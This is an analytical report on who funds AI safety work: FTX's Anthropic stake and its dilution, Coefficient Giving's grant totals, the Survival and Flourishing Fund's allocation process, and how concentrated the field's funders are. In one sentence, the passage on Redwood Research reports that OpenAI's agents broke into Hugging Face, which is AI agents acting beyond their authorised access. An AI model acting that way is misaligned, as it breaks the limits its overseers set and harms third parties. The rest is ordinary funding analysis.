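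The collapse of FTX threatened grants more than the investment in Anthropic. The bankruptcy estate could sell the Anthropic shares that FTX had bought for $500 million, but a grant left it nothing to sell, so it had to ask the recipient to return the money. A small nonprofit might already have spent that money on salaries. Any total for the Future Fund's support of AI safety depends on whether it counts the money the fund promised, the money it paid or the money recipients were able to keep.

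Christiano's Alignment Research Center received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation in July 2022, four months before the bankruptcy, according to Protos. Part of the centre later became METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. METR returned the $1.25 million in 2024, saying it now believed the money belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors.

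When the foundation made the grant, FTX owned a large share of Anthropic, so the centre had an indirect tie to a company whose models it might have to evaluate. That tie no longer exists. The estate has sold FTX's shares, METR has returned the money, and Bankman-Fried is in prison. The grant is therefore weak evidence about METR's independence today, which depends much more on who has funded it since.

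Protos also describes Amazon's stake in Anthropic as partly tied to Bankman-Fried, but the only connection is that both invested in the company. Amazon announced its first investment in September 2023, ten months after FTX went bankrupt.

### How later investors shrank the early stakes

When a company raises money, it normally issues new shares. Existing shareholders keep their shares, but those shares make up a smaller part of the company. This is called dilution. If new investors put in *M* and the company is worth *V* afterwards, they own *M/V* of it, and everyone else's percentage is multiplied by 1 − *M/V*.

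Most of the figures below come from *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*, by Singh. The last column assumes that each valuation includes the money raised in that round.

| Round | Who led or invested | Raised | Valuation | Share for the new money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, 2021 | Tallinn | $124 million | $461 million | 27% |
| Series B, 2022 | Bankman-Fried | $580 million | $3 billion | 19% |
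| Series C, 2023 | Spark Capital | $450 million | $4.5 billion | 10% |
| Series D, late 2023 | Menlo Ventures | $750 million | $18 billion | 4% |
| Early 2025 | Lightspeed | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 6% |
| Series F, late 2025 | Iconiq | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7% |
| Series G, early 2026 | GIC and Coatue | $30 billion | $380 billion | 8% |
| Series H, May 2026 | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and others | $65 billion | $965 billion | 7% |

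FTX's stake is the best one to follow because court filings give its size in January 2024. If the $3 billion valuation excluded the money raised in the round, Anthropic was worth $3.58 billion afterwards and FTX's $500 million bought 14.0 per cent. Series C would have cut that to 12.6 per cent, and Series D to 12.0 per cent. If the valuation included the new money, FTX started with 16.7 per cent and would have had 14.4 per cent after the same two rounds. Both 12.0 and 14.4 per cent are well above the 7.84 per cent in the filings.

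Investments by Amazon and Google probably account for much of the difference. In September 2023 Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion, and in October Google agreed to add up to $2 billion to an earlier investment. If the whole $6 billion had turned into shares when Anthropic was worth $18 billion, the two companies would have received a third of Anthropic, and FTX's 12.0 per cent would have become 8.0 per cent. What happened was more complicated, because the money came in stages, much of Amazon's took the form of loans that can convert into shares, and Anthropic also gave shares to its staff. Even so, investments of this size could dilute the early investors far more than the venture capital rounds did.

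An investor who still owned 7.84 per cent in January 2024 would have owned about 5.9 per cent after the four later rounds in the table. That stake would have been worth $57 billion at the May 2026 valuation, compared with the $1.34 billion that FTX's estate received. The true figure would be lower because the calculation leaves out new shares for staff and further investment by Amazon and Google.

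Tallinn kept shares, but he told Äripäev that several funding rounds had heavily diluted the holding of Metaplanet, his investment company. According to Ámbito, he still had 1.15 per cent after the May 2026 round, worth about $11.1 billion, or 185 times what he had paid. He had less say in the company but far more money at stake in it. Critics should therefore judge early investors' possible bias by the value of their shares and their control by their votes.

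### From early money to control

The first two rounds supplied less than 1 per cent of the $113 billion in the table, but they mattered because they paid for Anthropic's first two years, before any venture capital firm had led one of its rounds. Singh reports that even in 2023 several such firms were more interested in OpenAI. Anthropic might have found other backers in 2021, as Tallinn assumed in his request to Amodei, but FTX's $500 million would have been much harder to replace in 2022, when the company had about 40 staff and was still mainly doing research.

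Ordinary investors then gained a seat on Anthropic's board. Anthropic announced that Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital, had joined in connection with the 2023 round that her firm led. At least one later investor, Iconiq, has an indirect tie to the movement's largest donors, because its founder, Divesh Makan, sits on the board of Good Ventures. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* puts Iconiq's stake at about $17 billion, more than Tallinn's was worth in May 2026. The tie to Good Ventures is weak evidence of why Iconiq invested, since the firm manages money for wealthy people, including Mark Zuckerberg, and had turned Anthropic down before.

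Amazon was to own 14.7 per cent of Anthropic after its stock market listing in November 2026, and Google 13.7 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, but all of those shares are non-voting. The prospectus identified no other large shareholders and generally did not name investors with less than 5 per cent, so Moskovitz and Tallinn presumably each own less than that.

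Control of Anthropic depends mostly on two special shares. The prospectus assigns one, with 50.1 per cent of all votes, to Founder LLC, through which the founders keep control. The other allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in Anthropic, to appoint a majority of the board. Neither power belongs to Tallinn, Moskovitz or whoever bought FTX's shares. Anyone who claims that effective altruists control Anthropic today therefore has to show that they do so through the founders or the trustees. The founders' pledges to give money to charity don't settle the matter, because they don't oblige the founders to vote in any particular way.

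## Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk budget, 2014 to 2026

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than in any earlier year, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Global health has received more than any other cause, but the catastrophic-risk budget, which pays for work on AI and pandemics, has probably grown faster recently. Grants for technical AI safety more than tripled in 2025, while total giving rose by a little over half. Coefficient Giving's total spending on AI to date is harder to determine, and published figures differ by hundreds of millions of dollars.

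### What the three funds buy

Most of the catastrophic-risk budget runs through three funds. One of them, Navigating Transformative AI, pays for AI research, policy and training, and concentrates on the worst outcomes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) gives the example of an autonomous system that might design a deadly new pathogen. Tuna said in that interview that bias and job disruption deserve attention, but that Coefficient Giving has more to contribute on the safety of increasingly capable systems.

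The Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness fund belongs to the same division. George Rosenfeld, the division's deputy director, explained why the current course of AI worries him in a letter to his family and friends, *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026). Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity work, has a four-part plan: protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings that limit the spread of germs, detection systems that aren't limited to pathogens chosen in advance, and medical countermeasures that can be ready quickly. Some biosecurity grants are also partly about AI, because the fund covers biological risks that advances in AI could make worse, according to *Coefficient Giving Grant*, an entry on Longterm Wiki, a reference site that compiles public data about the field.

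The third fund covers work outside the other two. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* reports that the fund has made more than 250 grants, totaling over $400 million. It focuses mainly on AI and bioengineering, and its team includes Eli Rose, who directs "capacity building" for catastrophic risks. A count of AI grants that excludes this fund will therefore miss some of the money that brought people into AI safety.

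Berger considers training one of Coefficient Giving's best early bets. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project by Stanford students, which became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a programme that prepares people for careers in AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, with around 100 scholars, and accepts 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. It reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, though a programme this selective may admit many people who would have entered the field anyway. Berger disclosed in a footnote that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025, which gives him a conflict of interest in any decision about its funding.

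### AI grants by year

Coefficient Giving's *Annual Reviews* put total giving in 2022 at over $650 million, and an encyclopedia article, *Coefficient Giving*, gives the same figure for 2024. The technical AI figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Berger's letter. The figures for 2015 to 2019 are minimums because they include only a few known grants, mostly large ones. The table omits years without a comparable figure.

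| Year | AI grants | What the figure includes | All giving | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million | Future of Life Institute | – | – |
| 2016 | $6.1 million | Berkeley centre and MIRI | – | – |
| 2017 | $33.8 million | OpenAI and MIRI | – | – |
| 2019 | $57.9 million | Georgetown centre, MIRI and the future MATS | – | – |
| 2022 | – | – | Over $650 million | – |
| 2024 | $46 million | Technical safety only | Over $650 million | At most 7% |
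| 2025 | $157 million | Technical safety only | Over $1 billion | At most 16% |
| 2025 | Roughly $400 million | Public grants from the AI and Opportunities funds | Over $1 billion | At most 40% |

The two rows for 2025 differ widely because they define AI funding differently. The smaller figure leaves out governance, policy and training. The larger one comes from a count of the grants Coefficient Giving lists publicly, and includes some Opportunities grants that have little to do with AI. AI's share of all giving in 2025 was therefore probably between a sixth and two-fifths.

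The public list also seems incomplete. The count for 2025 was 226 grants across the two funds, but Berger's letter mentions more than 200 for technical safety alone. If both numbers are right and comparable, that leaves at most about 25 for policy, governance and training. It seems more likely that some technical grants were missing from the list. The true figure for AI could then be higher than $400 million, even after subtracting the Opportunities grants for other causes.

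The early figures vary widely from year to year because they count each grant in full in the year Open Philanthropy awarded it. OpenAI's $30 million covered three years and the Georgetown centre's $55 million covered five. If Open Philanthropy had paid every grant in the table in equal yearly instalments, the 2019 figure would fall from $57.9 million to about $25 million. These grants would also have supplied at least $12 million in 2018, when Open Philanthropy awarded none of them. Counting by award date is useful for tracking the funder's decisions, and counting by payment date for tracking how much money the field had to spend.

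### Why totals for AI differ

Longterm Wiki counts more than $336 million in AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving, about 12 per cent of its total giving. In an Associated Press interview from November 2025, the Chronicle of Philanthropy put Coefficient Giving's funding to build a field of researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI at more than $580 million, including the OpenAI grant.

The lower figure, $336 million, is probably out of date. It is 12 per cent of $2.8 billion, but the same page gives Coefficient Giving's total as more than $4 billion, which would make the share only about 8 per cent. The page also puts AI safety spending in 2024 at about $50 million. Berger reports $46 million for technical work alone that year, which would leave about $4 million for all other AI safety work.

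If the $336 million total covers only grants made before 2025, the $157 million in technical grants made that year would account for nearly two-thirds of the gap between the two totals. Policy and governance grants could explain much of the rest.

The Associated Press's lifetime total of $580 million is probably too low if it should include funding for people and institutions as well as research. If the two funds gave roughly $400 million in 2025, only $180 million would be left for the previous ten years. Seven early grants account for $98.6 million of that, and the technical grants of 2024 for another $46 million. That leaves about $35 million for every other AI grant over a decade, which seems implausibly little. The total therefore probably omits much of the Opportunities fund, as well as grants from the last weeks of 2025.

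Individual entries in the grants database raise smaller problems:

- **Grants that cover several years:** the think tank in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* received $11,510,081 over two years, so a count by payment date might assign only half of it to 2025.
- **Later corrections:** Longterm Wiki's *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reproduces a note that Open Philanthropy updated the amount of a $345,000 grant in March 2024. Two people who copied the database at different times could get different totals.
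- **New labels:** both of these entries now stand under Navigating Transformative AI, although their text still refers to the older focus area, "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". If staff moved any grants between categories when they renamed them, older counts by category won't match newer ones.
- **AI grants from the health budget:** Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving call worth $10 million to $30 million for work to ensure that advances in AI improve health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The money is for research, policy and field-building, and a search for "AI" would find it, but it isn't part of the catastrophic-risk budget.

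If Coefficient Giving's staff find a grant and another donor pays for it, the grant might be counted in Coefficient Giving's total, the donor's, both or neither. Muehlhauser's policy team has asked other donors to fund some grants because Good Ventures would not, so this uncertainty affects AI policy more than the overall figures suggest.

### From $4 billion to $8 billion

On the day it changed its name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had given more than $4 billion since 2014. Adding the $1 billion for 2025 would count most of it twice, because the year was nearly over. By May 2026 its website gave the total as over $5 billion, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving — Total Funding Raised*. Longterm Wiki dates the $5 billion figure to June 2025, but another of its pages gives "$4+ billion" for the same month. May 2026 fits Coefficient Giving's own statements better.

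The two announcements that day defined the "more than $4 billion" differently. In one, it was what Coefficient Giving had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give, and in the other, it was everything the organisation had directed. Rounding may hide the difference, because "more than $4 billion" can mean anything up to $5 billion and outside donors had added only about $300 million in the previous two years.

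The total for the couple's own giving also depends on the accounting year. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that they gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025. Berger's calendar-year figures imply closer to $800 million, since a little over $200 million of the $1 billion came from other donors. The totals may differ because the fiscal year ended before December, or because the couple paid some grants after approving them.

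In November 2026 the Associated Press put Coefficient Giving's lifetime total at more than $8 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of just over $5 billion in May. Global health accounts for more of the rise than AI does. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. It also announced its largest grant ever, $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, funded jointly with GiveWell. Adding the GiveWell commitment, the bed-net grant and the two largest known AI grants of 2026, which come to $196 million, would bring the total to about $6.5 billion, or less if part of the bed-net money came out of the GiveWell commitment.

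Other grants could make up some of the remaining $1.5 billion, and the May figure may have been closer to $6 billion than to $5 billion. The $8 billion probably also includes money that Coefficient Giving has promised but not yet paid. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) projects about $1 billion in grants from all donors in 2026, of which GiveWell had committed over $400 million by July. Some of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion will therefore probably reach charities in later years. GiveWell will also include this money in its own total, so adding the two organisations' figures together would count it twice.

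### A new name and more donors

Coefficient Giving adopted its current name on 18 November 2025 to attract donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz. According to Forbes India, "Co" refers to having many donors and "efficient" to cost-effectiveness. Outside donors gave over $100 million in 2024, roughly 15 per cent of the total, and over $200 million in 2025, roughly 20 per cent. They included Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Lucy Southworth, the wife of Google co-founder Larry Page. Tuna told the Associated Press that most of these donors do not belong to the effective altruism community.

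The new funds are modeled on a pooled fund to reduce lead poisoning. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists had been spending only $10 million to $15 million a year on the problem, which contributes to around a million deaths annually. A donor who had decided to work on lead suggested the fund, and twelve partners eventually committed more than $125 million. A $120 million fund for economic growth and scientific progress followed in 2025. The next fund, for a Strep A vaccine, has raised just over $140 million of its $200 million goal.

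None of these funds is for AI safety, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that most of the outside money has gone to global health. The growth in outside donors therefore doesn't show that the AI budget has become much less dependent on Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving offers donors menus of grants, partly for areas where it thinks a wider range of funders is especially important, though it doesn't name those areas. But its staff choose the grants on these menus, so an AI safety group could have several funders who all rely on the opinion of the same few grantmakers.

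### How the budget is set

The donors' wealth limits the budget. Forbes India estimated in late 2025 that Moskovitz personally had $11 billion, Good Ventures held about another $10 billion, and the couple had more in donor-advised funds. They intend to give away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, but it keeps growing.

If $21 billion earned 5 per cent a year, it would grow by $1.05 billion, so giving away $1 billion a year would never reduce it. To spend a fortune *A* over *N* years at a rate of return *r*, a donor has to give *rA* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*N*) each year. Moskovitz and Tuna were 41 and 40 at the time of the estimate. At 5 per cent, they would need to give $1.22 billion a year to spend it all in 40 years, or $1.69 billion a year to do so in 20. Both are well above the roughly $800 million they gave in 2025. The rate of return is an assumption, but a higher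 one would require them to give even more each year. Berger writes that Good Ventures is eager to give faster.

A small part of this wealth depends directly on a frontier lab. Forbes India valued the couple's Anthropic stake at $500 million in mid-November 2025, and it is probably worth much more now, because Anthropic's valuation had risen more than fivefold by May 2026. Coefficient Giving also has AI and biosecurity investments. In October 2026 the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets, announced that it would benefit from these investments (*Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). Any AI profits that go to the foundation will pay for malaria prevention instead of AI safety.

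Coefficient Giving's spending also depends partly on what it expects other donors to give. It described the $1 billion for GiveWell as a one-off surge, and said this was partly because it expects much more philanthropic money for this kind of work in future. It makes sense to spend sooner if others are likely to pay later. The new money could be very large. Transformer estimated in early 2026 that the pledges of Anthropic's seven founders would total nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever given.

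Staff divide the total by comparing how much good an extra dollar would do in each fund. If another $1 million would do more good in biosecurity than in AI, they should move money to biosecurity until an extra dollar would do equal good in both. To do this, they need a minimum standard that every grant must meet.

Coefficient Giving has a numerical bar for global health grants. Each dollar has to do as much good as giving $2,000 to an American who earns $50,000 a year. If a dollar's value to someone is inversely proportional to their income, it would be worth 100 times as much to a person with $500 a year as to that American. A charity would then have to do 20 times as much good with each dollar as giving that person the cash would.

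Coefficient Giving has no equivalent number for AI. It considers formal calculations less useful where the goal is hard to measure, such as a lower chance of a catastrophe, so staff set intermediate goals, compare grants qualitatively and rank them. This is reasonable, since nobody can observe a reduction in the probability of extinction. But outsiders can't check whether a grant for AI research was a better use of money than bed nets, and Coefficient Giving divides money between the two largely by judgment. Berger acknowledges that some budget decisions between worldviews and funds remain zero-sum.

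The bar for funding also depends on the size of the budget. GiveWell tries to set its threshold so that it can fund everything above it. In 2026 it lowered the threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times because it expected more money, and it estimates that this will allow around $90 million in grants that it might otherwise not have made. A larger AI budget should likewise fund projects that would once have been rejected, unless strong new projects appear.

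Berger's letter describes both approaches. In early 2025 staff concluded that better AI models had made safety experiments more practical, and that a shortage of money and people was now limiting the field more than a shortage of ideas. They issued a $40 million request for proposals on technical safety and changed the approval process to act faster. Technical grants rose by $111 million that year, so the $40 million did not cap spending across the whole programme.

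The other approach is to create organisations that could use much larger sums. According to Berger, many of Coefficient Giving's best grants were ones where staff had first recruited a founder or in effect built the organisation themselves. These grants were far above the funding bar, but staff would never have found them by comparing existing applications. This approach takes much more staff time per dollar at first. In March 2026 Berger warned that, for this reason, AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, though he hoped it would.

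### The large grants of 2026

Four months later Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit set up in June 2026 and first called Sequent. The grant was larger than Coefficient Giving's entire technical safety budget for 2025. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Berger calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" and estimates it at about four times what Musk gave OpenAI when it was a nonprofit.

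Resolution wants to use AI systems to speed up mathematical work on alignment and to combine that work with careful experiments. It argues that frontier models can now make real progress on theory, and that theoretical research gives them better ways to check their work than trying to raise test scores does. It would also consider evidence that alignment is hard a useful result. The money will pay for researchers and computing power, but not for training large models.

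Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. A small part of the base is for regranting to other alignment researchers and to shared services that the field relies on. Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder, although Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has results. The announcement gives no period for the grant, so anyone compiling yearly totals has to count either $108 million or $160 million in 2026, or guess how to spread the money over several years.

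The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had put MIRI's research through a long review before giving it $500,000. Resolution received up to 320 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, because Coefficient Giving now has ten more years of experience and can judge researchers by their earlier work. Resolution also believes that superintelligence may be only a few years away, in which case a year of investigation would use up much of the remaining time. Still, a new organisation has no record of its own to examine. Coefficient Giving had also been reluctant to supply too large a share of any group's budget, but it supplied all of Resolution's at the start, and a sole funder can't rely on others to notice what it missed.

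Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that Redwood was one of the two outside groups OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the headline, Redwood "runs on" the grant, which suggests heavy dependence but is not a budget figure. Philanthropy had therefore already paid for much of the outside expertise OpenAI used.

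Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, which was online by September 2026, takes Berger's second approach further by calling for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives on important problems that "no one owns". Coefficient Giving identifies the gaps and looks for people to fill them, whereas a normal request for proposals invites researchers to suggest projects. Before the call opened, Berger saw that a funder working this way could come to think it has all the answers and treat grantees almost like subcontractors. He wanted staff to stay open to people who know more about their own field. Staying open will be harder with founders who depend on Coefficient Giving for both the idea and the money.

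### The budget next to a lab's

Anthropic raised $16.5 billion in its two main funding rounds of 2025. That is about 40 times the roughly $400 million in grants on Coefficient Giving's public list for that year, and about 105 times its technical safety grants. Anthropic raised another $95 billion in the first half of 2026. The full Resolution grant is less than 0.2 per cent of that.

Fundraising is only a rough guide to a lab's yearly spending, because Anthropic can save some of the money for later years and also spends what its customers pay. Anthropic also does its own safety research, so the comparison does not separate safety spending from other spending. But the gap is too wide for these corrections to close. Coefficient Giving cannot match a lab's spending, so its grants have to work by supporting research that labs neglect, training people or influencing policy.

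The labs' wealth also makes this work more expensive, so part of the budget increase will go to paying the same researchers more. Some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at large AI companies, and consider those jobs about as useful. Berger doesn't plan to match such pay, but he is considering raising salaries and expects to help other safety groups do the same. Resolution already pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, though it can't match the equity that labs offer.

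## The other funders and how concentrated the field is

Coefficient Giving's public list shows roughly $400 million in 2025 grants from its AI and Opportunities funds. The next seven private funders together gave about $154 million. Some of these seven pass on money from the same people, so the number of funders overstates the number of independent donors.

### The private funders

Several figures below are estimates based on public announcements, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund figure includes some grants for other causes.

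| Funder | Yearly sum | Where the money comes from | Who chooses the grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million (2025) | Several major donors | Staff recommend, donors usually decide |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million (2025) | Jaan Tallinn | Changing panels of outside recommenders |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million (2025) | An endowment that also invests in companies | Staff |
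| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million (2025) | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Staff, through calls for academic proposals |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $10 million | Several donors | A very small staff |
| Manifund | $6 million (2025) | Several donors | Individual regrantors |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $3 million | Donors of all sizes | Fund managers |

Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview in 2018. Its staff design giving strategies for rich donors, recommend grants, and run a few funds of their own. The total that Longview's website says it has directed rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. At that rate it would direct about $350 million in 2026, though a few large grants may explain the increase so far. Most of this money belongs to Longview's clients, so Longview is mainly a second group of advisers.

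Macroscopic Ventures, formerly the Center for Emerging Risk Research, invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds. It plans to give $100 million in 2026, including to work on AI welfare and on cooperation between AI systems. It also supports another funder's call for proposals. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) describes the call, which offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer.

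Schmidt Sciences has weaker links to effective altruism than most of the other funders. Its $10 million programme paid for 27 projects, and its wider AI portfolio includes work to make AI more capable.

EA Funds has mainly served small projects. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (*July 2021*, 2021) reported that its Long-Term Future Fund made 18 grants worth $982,469 in July 2021. They also disclosed that the fund had recently received $675,000 from Tallinn, about two-thirds of that month's total. The fund could therefore depend heavily on one large donor even though it was open to small ones.

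The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced it in 2026, started with about $1 million and was still raising money. EA Funds argues that AI safety lacks organisations more than it lacks trained people, and that a first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a founder tries an idea. The starting money would pay for 40 grants of that size. Anyone can apply, because the fund's staff expect to find good projects they would not have thought to request.

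Manifund lets individual regrantors make their own decisions, publishes everything and can pay within days. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, started by a former BlackRock portfolio manager, also focuses on speed and makes some of its grants through Manifund.

The Audacious Project, based at the conference organisation TED, brings donors together to support a few large projects at a time. It has supported METR, but it is not an AI safety fund and has no yearly budget for the subject.

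### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses

Tallinn made money from Skype and cryptocurrency and invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, sees a "delicious irony" in wealth from Anthropic funding work to prevent extinction. Shapira was a recommender in the 2026 round.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds from late 2019 through 2025 total about $146 million, combining the 2025 round with the totals through 2024 in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) gives a similar figure of about $150 million for more than 300 projects. The fund planned to distribute another $20 million to $40 million in 2026, including $2 million to $4 million each for climate change, animal welfare and human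 self-enhancement.

Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the procedure, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls the "S-process", short for "simulation process". It works as follows:

1. An applicant normally needs a "speculation grant", an early payment from someone whom Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers trusts to make quick decisions.
2. Recommenders disclose their conflicts of interest, and the others vote on whether to exclude them from a decision.
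3. For each application, a recommender draws a curve. It starts at the value of the first dollar, never rises, and reaches zero at the point where more money would be useless.
4. The recommenders read each other's notes, discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
5. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much he values letting each of them allocate another dollar.
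6. Software then distributes the budget in small amounts. Each amount goes to the recommender whom Tallinn's curves rank highest at that point, and from there to the application that this recommender ranks highest.
7. Tallinn can adjust the results and has the final say.

Suppose Tallinn has $120,000 and two recommenders, Ana and Ben. He values the first dollar Ana allocates at 10 points and the first dollar Ben allocates at 8, and each value falls by one point for every $20,000 that recommender allocates. Ana allocates the first $40,000, which lowers the value of her next dollar to 8 points. She and Ben then split the remaining $80,000 equally, so Ana allocates $80,000 in total and Ben allocates $40,000.

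Ana values the first dollar to group X at 10 points and to group Y at 6, and each value falls by one point for every $10,000 that group receives. X gets her first $40,000, and the groups split her remaining $40,000 evenly, so X ends up with $60,000 and Y with $20,000. Ben only wants to fund group Z, so Z gets his $40,000 even if Ana considers Z worthless.

A group therefore needs one strong supporter with a budget, not a majority. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) contains an example. Its twelve recommenders worked in three tracks, one general, one focused on freedom and one on fairness. MIRI, the research group whose work Open Philanthropy had doubted in 2016, got $1,607,000, and 97 per cent of it came from the three recommenders in the Freedom Track. The general track gave MIRI only $46,000, although MIRI's president, Nate Soares,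 and chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were among its six members. One would expect this if the two had stood aside, but the announcement doesn't record who did.

To balance this, the fund added a simulated recommender in 2025 that averages everyone's curves, which favours groups with broad support. FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit, got $676,000 of its $919,000 through the simulated recommender, while MIRI got nothing through it.

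Tallinn still has a great deal of control over the outcome, because his curves determine how much each recommender can allocate. The Freedom Track's three recommenders allocated $13.99 million, although the fund had planned on $2 million to $4 million. The Fairness Track had the same number of recommenders and the same planned budget, but allocated $1.8 million. The difference probably reflects whose judgment Tallinn trusted.

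The recommenders also have little time. Mowshowitz (2025), one of the three people in the Freedom Track, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had worked well beyond the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application.

About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended in 2025 was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. At a rate of three to one, a group has to raise $100,000 elsewhere to collect a $300,000 pledge. The fund hopes matching will make groups less dependent on it. Tallinn may therefore end up paying less than the announced total if groups don't raise enough from other donors.

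### Money from governments and labs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created a research fund called The Alignment Project. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to contribute $7.5 million, which brought the total to more than £27 million, or about $34 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI says its contribution does not influence which projects the institute selects. Researchers who receive the money still have a direct tie to a lab, but a weaker one than if OpenAI chose them itself.

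Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also pooled money in the AI Safety Fund, which they set up in late 2023 with several philanthropists, including Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. The fund had just over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 groups that were chosen from over 100 proposals and shared more than $5 million. The Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, took over the fund in 2025 when the nonprofit that had managed it began to close.

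Some labs give credits for their products instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service to people who study the safety of models that anyone can download. Credits can't pay a salary, and they probably cost the lab less than their face value, so counting them as cash overstates the lab's contribution.

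The OpenAI Foundation could soon be much larger than any of these. Most of its wealth is a large stake in OpenAI. It planned to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, and had announced $130 million in grants by the middle of the year. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs its "AI resilience" work, which covers the safety of AI models but also biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. One estimate puts its AI safety grants for 2026 at $250 million, but the figure depends heavily on how much of this work counts as AI safety.

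### Which funders share the same money

Adding up every fund's announced total would count some grants twice. The simplest remedy is to count each dollar under the person or company that first gave it.

| Money | Where it also appears | Original source |
|---|---|---|
| $675,000 in 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | Tallinn |
| $9.62 million in 2023 | Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly Tallinn |
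| $7.5 million in 2026 | The Alignment Project | OpenAI |
| Over $10 million since 2023 | AI Safety Fund | Four companies, Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and other foundations |
| About $20 million planned for 2026 | Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others |

Lightspeed Grants ran a separate process from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023, but the latter says that Tallinn was the largest funder of both and that many of the same groups applied to both. In 2026, Habryka announced another fund, Lightcone Commons. He has helped develop Tallinn's grant procedure and manage the Long-Term Future Fund, and he runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which received a $1.3 million grant recommendation in Tallinn's 2025 round.

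Separate funders can still depend on the same source of wealth. Moskovitz, Tallinn, Macroscopic Ventures and Eric Schmidt all invested early in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation owns part of OpenAI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth both depend heavily on AI, and asks what would happen if the labs lost 80 per cent of their value. Stan similarly argues that independent scrutiny of the labs increasingly depends on their valuations. A commenter replied to Chen that safety funding might matter less after a crash. That would be true if the crash came from AI progress stalling, but less so if investors lost money while the models kept improving. Government grants are the main exception to this dependence on AI wealth, and so far they are small.

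### The largest funder's share

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 per cent of the $554 million that the eight private funders gave in 2025. That total counts philanthropic grants to outside groups and excludes governments, donors who give directly and the labs' own research. Some of Coefficient Giving's Opportunities grants may have been for other causes; if its real figure was $300 million, its share would be 66 per cent. The public list of its grants may also be incomplete; if the real figure was $500 million, the share would be 76 per cent.

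Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding up the results. One divided by that sum is the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated. For these eight funders that number is 1.8, so the field was slightly more concentrated than if two equal funders had provided all the money.

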